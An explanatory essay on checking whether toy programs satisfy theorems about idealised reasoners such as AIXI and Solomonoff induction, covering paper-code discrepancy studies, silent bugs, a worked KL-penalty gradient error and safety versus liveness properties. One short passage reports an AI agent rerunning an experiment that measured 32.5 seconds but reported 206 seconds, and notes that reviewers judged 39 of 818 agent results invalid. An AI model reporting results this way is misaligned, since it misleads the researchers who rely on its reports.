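# Checking that small implementations of idealised theories satisfy their theorems

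## What does it mean for a program to satisfy a theorem about something no computer can run?

Several theories of reasoning and agency describe an ideal, which is a mathematically defined predictor or agent that no computer can run, or that would take far too long to run. To see how an ideal behaves, researchers write a toy implementation, a small program meant to stand in for the ideal on small problems, and draw conclusions about the ideal from what the program does. The theory usually comes with guarantees, which are properties that a theorem establishes for an ideal or an algorithm under stated assumptions. A guarantee proved for the ideal may not hold for the toy implementation.

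Suppose a researcher writes a two-hundred-line program, calls it AIXI (one of the ideals described below), and runs it in a small maze, where it goes in circles. AIXI itself might circle in that maze, or the circling might come from a shortcut that made the program small enough to run, or from a mistyped sign.

### The ideals

Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging over every possible program. A program of length n bits starts with weight 2^−n, and programs whose output conflicts with the data are dropped. The method is a mixture predictor, meaning that it averages many hypotheses, weighted by prior belief and past success. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, restate the guarantee that Solomonoff proved in 1978. For data from any computable source,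 the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most K × ln √2 over an infinite run, where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source. For a 100-bit source, the total stays below 35.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds planning and is also uncomputable. It keeps a mixture over all computable environments, which take in actions and return observations and rewards, and it picks the actions with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that, by definition, no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

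*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals with uncertainty about mathematics by treating the probability of an unproved statement as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Its criterion is, roughly, that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time may earn unlimited profits from those prices at limited risk. This ideal is computable, and the paper gives an algorithm for it, but describes the algorithm as "ultimately impractical".

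The remaining ideal is a family of agents that act on proofs about each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Its agent FairBot cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. With no limit on proof length, FairBot is uncomputable against arbitrary opponents, because no program can decide in general whether a proof exists. A limit makes FairBot computable, but very slow if the limit is generous.

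### Degrees of uncomputability

Uncomputable quantities differ in ways that matter for approximating them. The distinction that matters to Leike and Hutter is whether a quantity is limit computable, meaning that some ordinary program, left running, produces a series of guesses that converge on the right value. You can stop the program at any time and take the latest guess, but you can't tell how good it is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

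To guess whether a given program ever halts, a machine can start with the answer "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but running the program never confirms a "no".

Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x, written M(x), is somewhat easier to approximate. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^−n to a total whenever a program of length n prints x. The total only rises, so it is always a lower bound on M(x). A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such totals, which can rise or fall as they grow. The running ratio is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound, and predictions are only limit computable.

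AIXI is harder because it is not limit computable, meaning that no series of finite computations converges to its choices. Part of the difficulty is that an agent that must take the best action has to compare expected rewards, and when two actions have exactly equal value, no estimate is fine enough to confirm that they are equal. An ε-optimal agent, whose expected reward is always less than some small ε below the best, doesn't need to detect such ties.

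Hutter's original definition of value is also a problem, because it counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever, while the mixture contains environments that may stop. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a tiny reward, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Action α has the higher expected reward, but the original definition selects β. The paper's replacement, the recursive value function, counts every reward received. With it, an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, and ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so accepting ε-optimality instead of exact optimality loses little.

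The proof that AIXI is not limit computable applies only to the original definition, and to universal machines that Leike and Hutter built for the purpose. On those machines, even the ε-optimal agent is not limit computable under that definition. For exactly optimal AIXI with the recursive value, Leike and Hutter prove that it is uncomputable on every universal machine and at most one level above limit computability. These bounds leave open whether it is limit computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still says only that exact AIXI "may be as hard as" that higher level.

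| Ideal | Can a computer run it? | What a finite computation yields |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior M(x) | No | Lower bounds that only rise |
| Solomonoff's prediction of the next symbol | No | Converging guesses with unknown error |
| AIXI, exactly optimal, original value | No | On some universal machines, not even converging guesses |
| AIXI, ε-optimal, recursive value | Not on every universal machine | Converging guesses with unknown error |
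| Logical inductor | Yes, at impractical cost | Definite prices for each day, with no computable deadline for accuracy |
| FairBot, unlimited proofs | Not in general | "Cooperate" once a proof turns up, but no general way to confirm "defect" |
| FairBot, proofs up to length N | Yes, slowly | A definite answer |

The positive result about AIXI shows that a program exists whose output converges to the right value, but it gives no running time after which the output is within, say, ten per cent of that value. Saying that a toy program "approximates AIXI" therefore doesn't specify how large its error is until the programmer proves a separate bound for that program.

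### From theorem to run

A theorem covers some algorithm or ideal, a programmer turns the algorithm into code, and a machine runs the code with finite-precision numbers for a finite time. A conclusion drawn from a toy implementation can fail at any of these three steps.

#### The toy may fall under a different theorem

This is certain for Solomonoff induction. The argument Leike and Hutter use to show that M is uncomputable works against any predictor a computer can run. It uses a sequence in which each symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. But the sequence is computable, because running the predictor is enough to generate it, so the ideal predictor would learn to predict it with a finite total error.

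So no small implementation has a guarantee that covers every computable source. A mixture of a thousand hypotheses has a guarantee that covers only those thousand. If hypothesis ν has prior weight w, the mixture's probability for any string x is at least w × ν(x). This inequality, called dominance, limits how much worse the mixture can do than any of its members.

Proof-based agents have a milder form of the same gap between theorem and program. Barasz and colleagues describe agents that one could program, but prove their theorems about formulas of arithmetic. They call this a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by noting that bounded versions of Löb's theorem exist. The program version of FairBot searches all proofs up to length N, and it cooperates with its copy "if N is large enough". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a new bounded theorem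 for such agents. Neither result applies to a toy implementation whose N is too small.

#### The code may not be the algorithm

Ordinary bugs belong here, and so do misreadings. To judge code, a tester needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and changes in notation between papers can make it hard to get right. In their 2015 paper on AIXI, Leike and Hutter write V for Hutter's original value and W for the recursive one. Their 2017 paper swaps the letters and notes the change in a footnote. A programmer who took the formula for V from the earlier paper and the theorems about V from the later one would produce code that runs without errors but implements the wrong agent. In the two-action example, it would choose β, where the agent in the theorems chooses α.

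#### Rounding, sampling or truncation may spoil a correct algorithm

A program can cut a calculation short and still satisfy a theorem if the proof allows for the resulting error. For an agent that already knows its environment, Leike and Hutter stop planning at the point where the remaining discounted rewards carry less than ε/2 of the total weight, and the agent is still ε-optimal. If each reward counts for 95 per cent of the one before and ε is 0.1, the agent has to plan 59 steps ahead. A toy implementation that plans only ten steps ahead leaves out about 60 per cent of the weight, so the proof doesn't cover it.

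Rounding can invalidate a proof in ways that no experiment would reveal. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues sets approximate prices, with errors small enough that the traders together can gain at most 2^−n on day n, so their total gains stay below 1. If the daily limit on gains were instead fixed at a millionth, the permitted total would grow without limit and the proof would fail, although a run of a thousand days could show a gain of no more than a thousandth. Sampling also introduces chance, so an estimate from a hundred simulated futures can rank two actions wrongly even if the code is correct.

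### Why good results are weak evidence

A mixture predictor can predict well even when its code is wrong, so good predictions don't show that a program matches the theory. Suppose a bug gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of 2^−12 where the paper has 2^−10. By the dominance inequality, the correct program loses at most 10 bits to the true hypothesis over the whole sequence, and the faulty program at most 12, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the data. Over 10,000 symbols, those limits differ by 0.0002 bits per symbol, which is too little to see on a learning curve. Leike and Hutter cite a more general fact about the ideal itself: a universal mixture remains universal when any other environment from the class is mixed into it, as long as the original mixture keeps some weight.

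A correct program can still perform badly. Two copies of the bounded FairBot defect against each other, as their definition requires, if their limit N is too short for the proof they need. AIXI itself can fail to learn to act well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts out nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. A faithful implementation with that prior may never try anything else, however poor the policy is.

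Logical induction is the most awkward case. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day after which the statement's price stays close to $1. Such a function would let us decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. A correct logical inductor can therefore misprice a theorem for longer than any experiment lasts.

I would not throw performance away entirely as evidence.

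If a program breaks a numerical bound on a problem its own theorem covers, the program has a fault somewhere. Its score reveals the fault only when compared with the bound.

### What a check can use instead

Software testers need a way to decide whether an output is right, which they call an oracle. (This is unrelated to the halting oracle of computability theory, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program stops.) An oracle for a sorting routine is easy to write. For Solomonoff induction, no table of right answers exists, because filling it in would require running the ideal itself, which no computer can do.

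Partial oracles exist, and they can catch some wrong values. The running total for M(x) never falls, so if a search has already reached 0.2, a toy that reports M(x) as 0.1 is wrong. The same check would pass a toy that reports 0.3, though that value may also be wrong.

A program can also be checked against an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step of a run. Dominance is one, and checking it reveals the bug that the learning curve did not show. On data that strongly favour the true hypothesis, the faulty mixture's probability falls to about a quarter of the lower bound set by the correct weight of 2^−10. The invariant has to be one that the theory satisfies. Under M, the probabilities of all the one-symbol extensions of x add up to less than the probability of x, because some programs print x and then nothing more. A test that required the two to be equal would therefore reject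 a correct implementation of M. Solomonoff's normalised version of M does satisfy the equality, and it predicts just as well, so the specification has to make clear which version the program is meant to compute.

An invariant can hold on a thousand test sequences and fail on the next. A proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step of a formal proof, can establish that the invariant holds for all inputs. But the proof applies only to the specification that a person wrote. If that person copied the definition of V from the wrong paper, the software can accept a valid proof about an agent that takes action β.

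## How often does research code depart from the paper it implements?

Published research code sometimes implements a different method from the one in its paper, like the hypothetical program that mixes up V and W. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens. The existing counts come from users' complaints and from AI searches of small samples, and they leave out much of what could go wrong in a toy implementation.

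### What the counts cover

A paper-code discrepancy is a meaningful conflict between the method a paper describes and what its code does. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected real discrepancies from two sources. The first was GitHub, where researchers publish code and users can file public "issues" about it. A language model picked out 232 candidates from 10,636 issues in 1,890 repositories linked to papers, and a manual check left 59. The second source was 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper, which gave another 65. Two stronger models then compared each case with the paper and the code, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand, leaving 92 discrepancies in 72 papers.

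In 55 per cent of the 92 cases, the code does something different from what the paper describes. One paper, for instance, describes adjusting the signals inside a neural network by multiplying them by one learned number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so it can never amplify a signal or shift it downwards. In the other cases, either the code contains an important component that the paper never mentions, or the paper describes a step that the code lacks.

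Discrepancies in the algorithm, such as a changed order of steps, make up 25 per cent of the collection. Another 24 per cent are in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. The rest are in the model, the evaluation, the data or the training procedure. Theorems are usually about the algorithm or the loss, so about half of the discrepancies could stop a theorem from applying to the code.

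Dividing 72 papers by 1,890 repositories would not give a meaningful measure of prevalence, because an issue exists only where somebody compared the code with the paper and reported a mismatch. In addition, some of the repositories are reimplementations by outsiders. And the definition excludes ordinary bugs, on the grounds that they are unrelated to the paper's description, and default settings that a user can change back to the paper's values.

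The collection is incomplete even for the papers in it. Baumgärtner and Gurevych took 20 of them, checked the extra discrepancies that three language models reported, and ended up with 129 distinct discrepancies. That is more than six per paper, compared with about 1.3 in the main collection. All 20 papers already had at least one known discrepancy, so they may have more than the average paper.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, come closer to a random sample. They started with the 742 papers selected as spotlights at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. The researchers drew 50 of the 241 at random and kept the 36 for which they had the materials and computing power. AI agents compared the papers' main results with the code and recorded 238 contradictions, which involve 669 separate measurements in the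 papers' main tables. Of the contradictions, 41 concern settings such as the learning rate and another 41 concern the training objective. In one case, the code squares a distance that the paper leaves unsquared, which changes the gradient used in training.

The agents reported a contradiction in the training objective in 22 papers. No human validated the 238 findings, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading them as error rates. If the agents were right about the 22 papers, the problem is common among well-regarded papers.

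The same project has firmer evidence on whether the published numbers can be reproduced. Human reproducers, with help from coding agents, followed each paper's stated set-up five times. Their scores were compatible with the published ones on 1,029 of 1,463 measurements (70 per cent). For another 183, the experiment ran but gave an incompatible score. The reproducers could not obtain scores for the rest because they lacked files, computing power or working code. A compatible score does not rule out a contradiction between paper and code, because altering a formula may barely change the result.

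Ordinary bugs seem to be common too. *scicode-lint* (2026), which describes a tool that searches scientific Python code for mistakes in method, reports verified bugs in 12 of 17 papers that apply machine learning to science. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 47 to 87 per cent, even if the sample were random. Wang and colleagues describe one such bug, in which a program for loading test images gave all 10,000 of them the same label without any error message. One model's loss on those images fell from 8.898 to 2.288 after a repair. The paper reports 2.303.

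The bioinformatics benchmark in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does not measure how often code departs from its paper, because its inconsistent pairs are artificial. The researchers took 48 software projects and matched sentences from the papers with functions in the code. They counted a pair as consistent only if three experts all agreed that the function does what the sentence describes. They created inconsistent pairs by matching a sentence with some other function, from the same project or a different one. A program can learn to reject these pairs by recognising that the function is the wrong one, without learning to find a wrong formula in the right function.

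None of these collections focuses on implementations of idealised theories such as AIXI. The evidence for those consists of individual cases. In one, an attempt to replicate the published scores of MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, failed.

### How many discrepancies AI can find

The lack of good counts would matter less if language models could find discrepancies reliably, because researchers could then check each program before using it. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models a paper together with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7 per cent). Models had the most trouble with components that appear in the code but not in the paper, probably because any codebase contains many details that no paper would mention, and the model has to decide which matter.

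Later scores are much better. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. Some list the paper's claims and look for each one in the code. Others list the code's notable features and look for each one in the paper, which can reveal components that the paper leaves out. On the same 92 discrepancies, GPT-5.4 found 58.7 per cent when it worked alone and 80.4 per cent as part of this system. About 94 per cent of the system's reports were correct, leaving aside valid reports of discrepancies outside the 92.

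The two papers used different models to judge whether a report matched a known discrepancy, so the rise from 46.7 to 80.4 per cent is not an exact measure of progress. Some of the answers may also have been in the newer models' training data, since GitHub issues are public. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that most of the leading models did worst on the most recent papers, which suggests that models do better on papers they were trained on. However, Liu and colleagues also tested their system on 20 papers from ICML 2025 and ICLR 2026, another leading conference, and it reported 45 valid discrepancies and only 3 false ones.

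Running such a tool on a toy implementation takes few resources and is worthwhile. If it finds no discrepancies, that is limited evidence that the code matches the paper, because the best system missed 18 of the 92 known discrepancies.

### Bugs that leave the score alone

Researchers often assume that their code is right if the program performs as expected. Leotta, Olianas and colleagues tested this assumption in *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?* (2019) by planting bugs in two programs from scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. They used a tool that makes one small change at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus, to create 576 faulty versions of a neural network and 732 of logistic regression, a simpler classification method. They ran every version on nine datasets and compared its accuracy with that of the original.

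Accuracy stayed the same in 65 per cent of the runs for the neural network and 77 per cent for logistic regression. The headline finding that most bugs are silent is based on these figures, but they include runs in which the program never reached the faulty line, so the bug could not have had any effect. This happened in 39 per cent of runs for the neural network and 51 per cent for logistic regression. Among the runs that did reach the faulty line, 42 and 52 per cent respectively kept the same accuracy.

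Those shares are still high, and most of the bugs that did show up caused a crash, which is easy to notice. Only 9 per cent of the neural network's runs and 5 per cent of the others finished with a different accuracy. In about one in seven of these, the bug slightly improved the accuracy.

About 1 per cent of the bugs cut accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on one dataset and by no more than 5 on each of the other eight. Leotta and colleagues call these bugs dangerous. One was a flipped sign in logistic regression, which cut accuracy by 38 points on a dataset of body measurements and changed it by less than 1.5 points on every other dataset. The library's own tests missed two of the 13 dangerous bugs, including this one.

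The experiment covers two algorithms and simple, mechanical bugs, so its percentages may not apply to other programs. Measuring accuracy can also miss bugs, because a bug can change every probability a program computes without changing any of its answers. A mixture predictor's guarantees are about probabilities, so a test that compares the probabilities themselves would catch more bugs.

Bugs are also easier to see in small problems. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of tiny diagnostic tasks for programs that learn a reward or a behaviour from human data. Each task isolates one aspect of performance, so a failure narrows down where the fault lies, whereas a low score on a realistic benchmark could have many causes. In a case study, the tasks exposed design flaws in a popular program that learns rewards from human preferences.

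### The KL penalty, worked through

A flaw in the training of language models shows how far a very small problem can go. In reinforcement learning, a training program samples answers from the model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far, many training programs subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If π is the policy, meaning the probabilities that the trained model gives to its possible answers, and ref is a fixed reference model, the penalty is

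KL(π, ref) = the sum over all answers y of π(y) × ln(π(y)/ref(y)).

Programs can't compute this sum exactly because a language model has too many possible answers, so they estimate it from a sample of them. A common shortcut is to put the estimate directly into the loss and let software differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this usually gives the wrong gradient. They say the problem may affect two open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, and point out that the same loss appears in the pseudocode for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm.

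#### The correct gradient

Suppose there are two possible actions. The policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and the reference gives them (0.9, 0.1). The policy's parameters are two logits, which are scores that the softmax formula turns into probabilities. When the first logit rises slightly, ln π changes at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for action 1 and −0.5 for action 2.

The log-ratio ln(π/ref) is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 for action 1 and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609 for action 2. The divergence is their average under the policy, 0.511. To get its derivative, multiply each action's probability, log-ratio and rate of change, and add up the results:

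0.5 × (−0.588) × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.609 × (−0.5) = −0.147 − 0.402 = −0.549.

(The product rule also gives a second sum, the average rate of change of ln π, which is always zero because probabilities add up to 1.) The negative sign means that raising the first logit reduces the divergence, as it should, since the reference prefers action 1.

#### What the shortcut computes

The simplest estimate, which practitioners call k1, is the log-ratio for the action the program samples. The reference is fixed, so the derivative of k1 is the derivative of ln π, which is 0.5 for action 1 and −0.5 for action 2. The two actions are equally likely, so the derivative averages to 0 and the penalty has no systematic effect on training.

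GRPO uses the k3 estimate, which John Schulman described in a blog post. With r = ref/π, the estimate equals r − 1 − ln r, and its derivative is (1 − r) times the rate of change of ln π. For action 1, r is 1.8 and the derivative is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. For action 2, r is 0.2 and the derivative is 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The average is −0.4, which has the right sign but the wrong size.

This −0.4 is the exact gradient of a different quantity, KL(ref, π), which swaps the two distributions. Its weights are the reference probabilities, so its derivative is −(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5)) = −0.4.

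Both errors have the same source. The policy affects the average through the number the program computes for each action and through how often each action comes up, but automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate accounts for only the first effect.

A third estimate, k2, is half the square of the log-ratio. It makes the table more interesting.

| Term in the loss | Average value | Derivative for action 1 | Derivative for action 2 | Average derivative |
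|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.511 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.734 | −0.294 | −0.805 | −0.549 |
| k3 | 0.511 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Exact KL(π, ref) | 0.511 | | | −0.549 |

A tester who compared only the average values with the exact divergence would pass k1 and k3 and reject k2. But training uses the gradient, and k2 is the only one of the three with the right gradient.

#### How exact enumeration exposes the mismatch

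To check the gradient, the tester replaces random sampling with a loop over both actions, computes the program's derivative for each, and averages the two derivatives, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This gives the program's average gradient with no sampling error. To get the correct value independently and without calculus, the tester raises the first logit by 0.001 and computes the full sum again. The divergence falls from 0.51083 to 0.51028, a rate of about −0.549. A program that returns 0 or −0.4 is wrong, because sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

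A test that only checks whether training reaches the reference would miss the k3 error, because both KL(π, ref) and KL(ref, π) are smallest when the policy equals the reference. Tang and Munos found in small experiments that k3 does reduce the divergence, though more slowly. The two divergences lead to different policies once there is a reward. Suppose action 2 earns a reward of 1, action 1 earns nothing, and the penalty has a weight of 1. According to Tang and Munos's formulas, the best policy chooses action 2 about 23 per cent of the time under the intended penalty and about 32 per cent under the penalty that k3 actually applies. With k1, the penalty has no effect on average, so the policy moves towards choosing action 2 every time.

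The two-action test has only one step, so it misses an error that takes at least two steps to appear. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and programs usually add up a separate penalty for each token. Tang and Munos show that this ignores the effect of early tokens on later penalties, even when the gradient for each single token is right. Suppose the policy makes two choices in a row, with separate parameters for each. Its probabilities for the first choice match the reference, at (0.5, 0.5). If it picks action 1, the second choice has a divergence of 0.511, as above, and if it picks action 2, the second choice has none. Picking action 1 less often would lower the total, and the exact derivative with respect to the first logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.511 = 0.128. The token-by-token loss gives a derivative of 0, even with k2.

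#### What happens in real training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, made a similar comparison on short sequences of zeros and ones, for which they could compute the exact gradient. They also tested the main alternative to the shortcut, which is to subtract the estimate from the reward. The program then treats the estimate as a fixed number and multiplies it by the rate of change of ln π. Of the four combinations they tested, only k1 in the reward had the right average gradient. In the two-action example, k1 in the reward also gives the correct gradient, −0.549, while k3 in the reward gives −0.149. Using k3 in both places gives −0.149 − 0.4 = −0.549, because each place supplies the part of the gradient that the other lacks.

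They then trained two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training partly or completely collapsed with k3 in the reward at every penalty weight they tried, and was unstable at some weights with k1 in the loss. It was stable with k3 in the loss, the version GRPO uses, despite the wrong gradient. But k1 in the reward gave better models. For the smaller model at the lowest penalty weight, the average gain was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training material.

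This is decent evidence that the error worsens results in practice, but the scores are a poor way to decide which gradient is correct. In another experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, Shah and colleagues got the best results with no penalty. The effects of the mistake also vary between experiments. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains language models that don't write strictly from left to right, reports severe instability with k3 in the loss and stable training only with k2. A researcher who saw only one of these experiments could conclude that k3 is harmless or that it is unusable, depending on the experiment.

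*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a fix, k3+, which has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. In the two-action example, it gives the correct value, 0.511, and the correct gradient, −0.549. But the gradient of k2 is also biased when the answers come from an earlier version of the policy, as often happens in large training runs.

Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" for KL(ref, π), but Shah and colleagues use it for KL(π, ref). A programmer given a specification for "the reverse KL penalty" could therefore implement the wrong one, and the program would still run.

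The case also shows a limit of comparing code with papers. If a program copies GRPO's loss from the paper's pseudocode, comparing the two will show no discrepancy. The loss itself conflicts with the penalty it is supposed to apply, and finding that conflict requires a calculation.

### Where discrepancies come from

Most discrepancies probably have innocent causes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych mention that different people may write the paper and the code, and that authors simplify a method to make the text readable. Sometimes the code changes after the paper is finished, or an author runs a new experiment and doesn't update the description. In the case studies by Xu and colleagues, the most common cause was authors leaving out details they considered inessential. Such details can matter to someone who wants to apply a theorem, because truncation or rounding may be enough to invalidate the proof.

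Copying spreads mistakes. Tang and Munos describe later papers that reuse the faulty penalty from earlier ones. Agreement between two programs is therefore weak evidence that they are correct if one is based on the other.

AI-written research is a newer source of mismatches between papers and code. *PaperDoctor* (2026) examines papers from Agents4Science, a conference for research with AI systems as the main authors. One paper on chemical catalysts describes turning materials into lists of 768 numbers with SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, but the code never loads SciBERT and uses a different model that produces lists of 384 numbers. Readers could not have noticed this from the paper alone. Another paper, on modelling tumours, states an error bound without the definitions needed to check it, so there is no specification to compare the code with.

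AI agents can also reach the correct number by an invalid method. When Wang and colleagues had agents rerun published experiments, one agent measured a running time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset. Two people reviewed 818 results from such reruns and judged 39 invalid. Two AI auditors inspected the same results, and the better one caught 31 of the 39.

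## Which guarantees can a finite test refute?

A test runs a program for a finite time, so it can refute a guarantee only if some finite output contradicts it. A single string to which the mixture gives too little probability refutes dominance. But no finite test can refute a guarantee that predictions converge to the true probabilities, because a program that has predicted badly for a million steps may predict well from then on.

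### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if every violation of it shows up at some finite point, and a liveness property if no finite run can violate it. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of program states, in which a program that halts repeats its last state forever, and a property as a set of executions.

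A safety property is one where every violating execution reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "Two processes never write to the same file at once" is an example. A liveness property is one where every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. Termination is an example, since a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "halts within 1,000 steps", makes it a safety property.

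Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains the original one, and it is all that a finite run can refute. If a sorting program must eventually return the sorted list, the safety part is that it never returns a wrong list. If predictions must converge, any finite beginning can continue in a way that converges, so the safety part allows every execution and no finite test can refute the guarantee.

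These definitions concern single executions, but many guarantees about prediction concern averages over all possible data. To apply the definitions to these guarantees, the tester can list the program's predictions for every possible string of n − 1 symbols at each stage n, and treat the growing list as a single execution.

A tester who can inspect the code can sometimes show that a program will never halt. If a deterministic program receives no further input and returns to a state it has already been in, it will repeat the same loop forever. This conclusion relies on reasoning about the program, and the output alone would not support it.

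### What could contradict each kind of guarantee

| Kind of guarantee | Example | What would contradict it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identity | The probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to that of x | One string where they don't | Safety |
| Inequality at each step | Dominance | One string where it fails | Safety |
| Cumulative bound, known constant | Total expected squared error is at most 0.347 | A step at which the total passes 0.347 | Safety |
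| Bound, unknown constant | Total expected squared error is finite | No finite run | Liveness |
| Statement about the limit | Predictions converge to the truth | No finite run | Liveness |
| Optimality over an infinite class, fixed prior | Highest average reward over all computable environments | A better policy, but nobody can compute the averages | Safety |
| Optimality over an infinite class, no prior | No policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Nothing, because every policy qualifies | Both |

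When a guarantee concerns a quantity that builds up over time, whether a finite test can refute it depends on how the theorem combines the values from each step. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) extend safety and liveness to numerical quantities in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*. One response longer than ten seconds refutes the claim that a server's longest response time is at most ten seconds. No finite run can refute an upper or lower bound on the server's average response time over an infinite run, because later responses can still move the average to either side of the bound.

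Discounted sums are easier to test because later terms can change them only a little. For example, if the earlier agent that has to plan 59 steps ahead receives rewards between 0 and 1, a tester who has watched 59 steps of a run knows that run's discounted reward to within 0.05 and can reject any claimed value outside that range. No finite run could refute a claim about the same agent's long-run average reward.

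### The error bound for a mixture predictor

The main guarantee for a mixture predictor is a cumulative bound. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* derives it for binary data. Let μ be the true source, ξ the mixture, and w the prior weight of μ in ξ.

By dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x) for every string x, so ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w). The right-hand side doesn't depend on the length of x, so the final bound doesn't grow with the length of the run.

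The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each conditional on the symbols before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, with one log-ratio for each symbol. The average log-ratio at step t, over strings drawn from μ, is the expected KL divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities at that step. If d_t stands for this divergence, then

d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n ≤ ln(1/w).

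Pinsker's inequality converts divergence into squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the prediction is z, the inequality is 2(y − z)² ≤ KL. The expected squared error at step t is therefore at most half of d_t, and

total expected squared error ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

Hutter shows in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the same argument works for any finite or countable class of hypotheses that includes the true source. That paper allows larger alphabets and sums the squared errors over all symbols, so its bound is ln(1/w), without the factor of 1/2. On binary data, this sum counts the same squared difference twice, once for 0 and once for 1. A tester who combines the error from one paper with the bound from the other will be off by a factor of two.

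### Two coins

Suppose the class contains two coins, one that produces a 1 with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. Each has prior weight 1/2, so the bound is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347.

Let the true coin be the 1/4 coin. A correct mixture predictor starts at 1/2, and its first squared error is (1/2 − 1/4)² = 0.0625. The first toss is a 0 with probability 3/4, which lowers the weight of the wrong coin to 1/4 and leaves the prediction off by 1/8. Otherwise the weight of the wrong coin rises to 3/4 and the prediction is off by 3/8. The expected squared error at step 2 is therefore

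3/4 × 1/64 + 1/4 × 9/64 = 0.0469.

The errors keep shrinking, and over an infinite run they add up to 0.327, which is 94 per cent of the bound. By symmetry, the figures are the same if the true coin is the 3/4 coin.

The table compares the running totals for two faulty programs. One never updates and predicts 1/2 at every step, so its squared error is always 0.0625. The other always predicts 1/4.

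| Step | Correct mixture | Always 1/2 | Always 1/4, true coin 1/4 | Always 1/4, true coin 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.202 | 0.313 | 0 | 1.250 |
| 6 | 0.222 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.500 |

The program that never updates breaks the bound at step 6. The program that always predicts 1/4 scores perfectly when the true coin is the 1/4 coin, which is better than the correct program does, but it breaks the bound at step 2 when the true coin is the 3/4 coin. The theorem covers every source in the class, so a test has to try each one as the true source.

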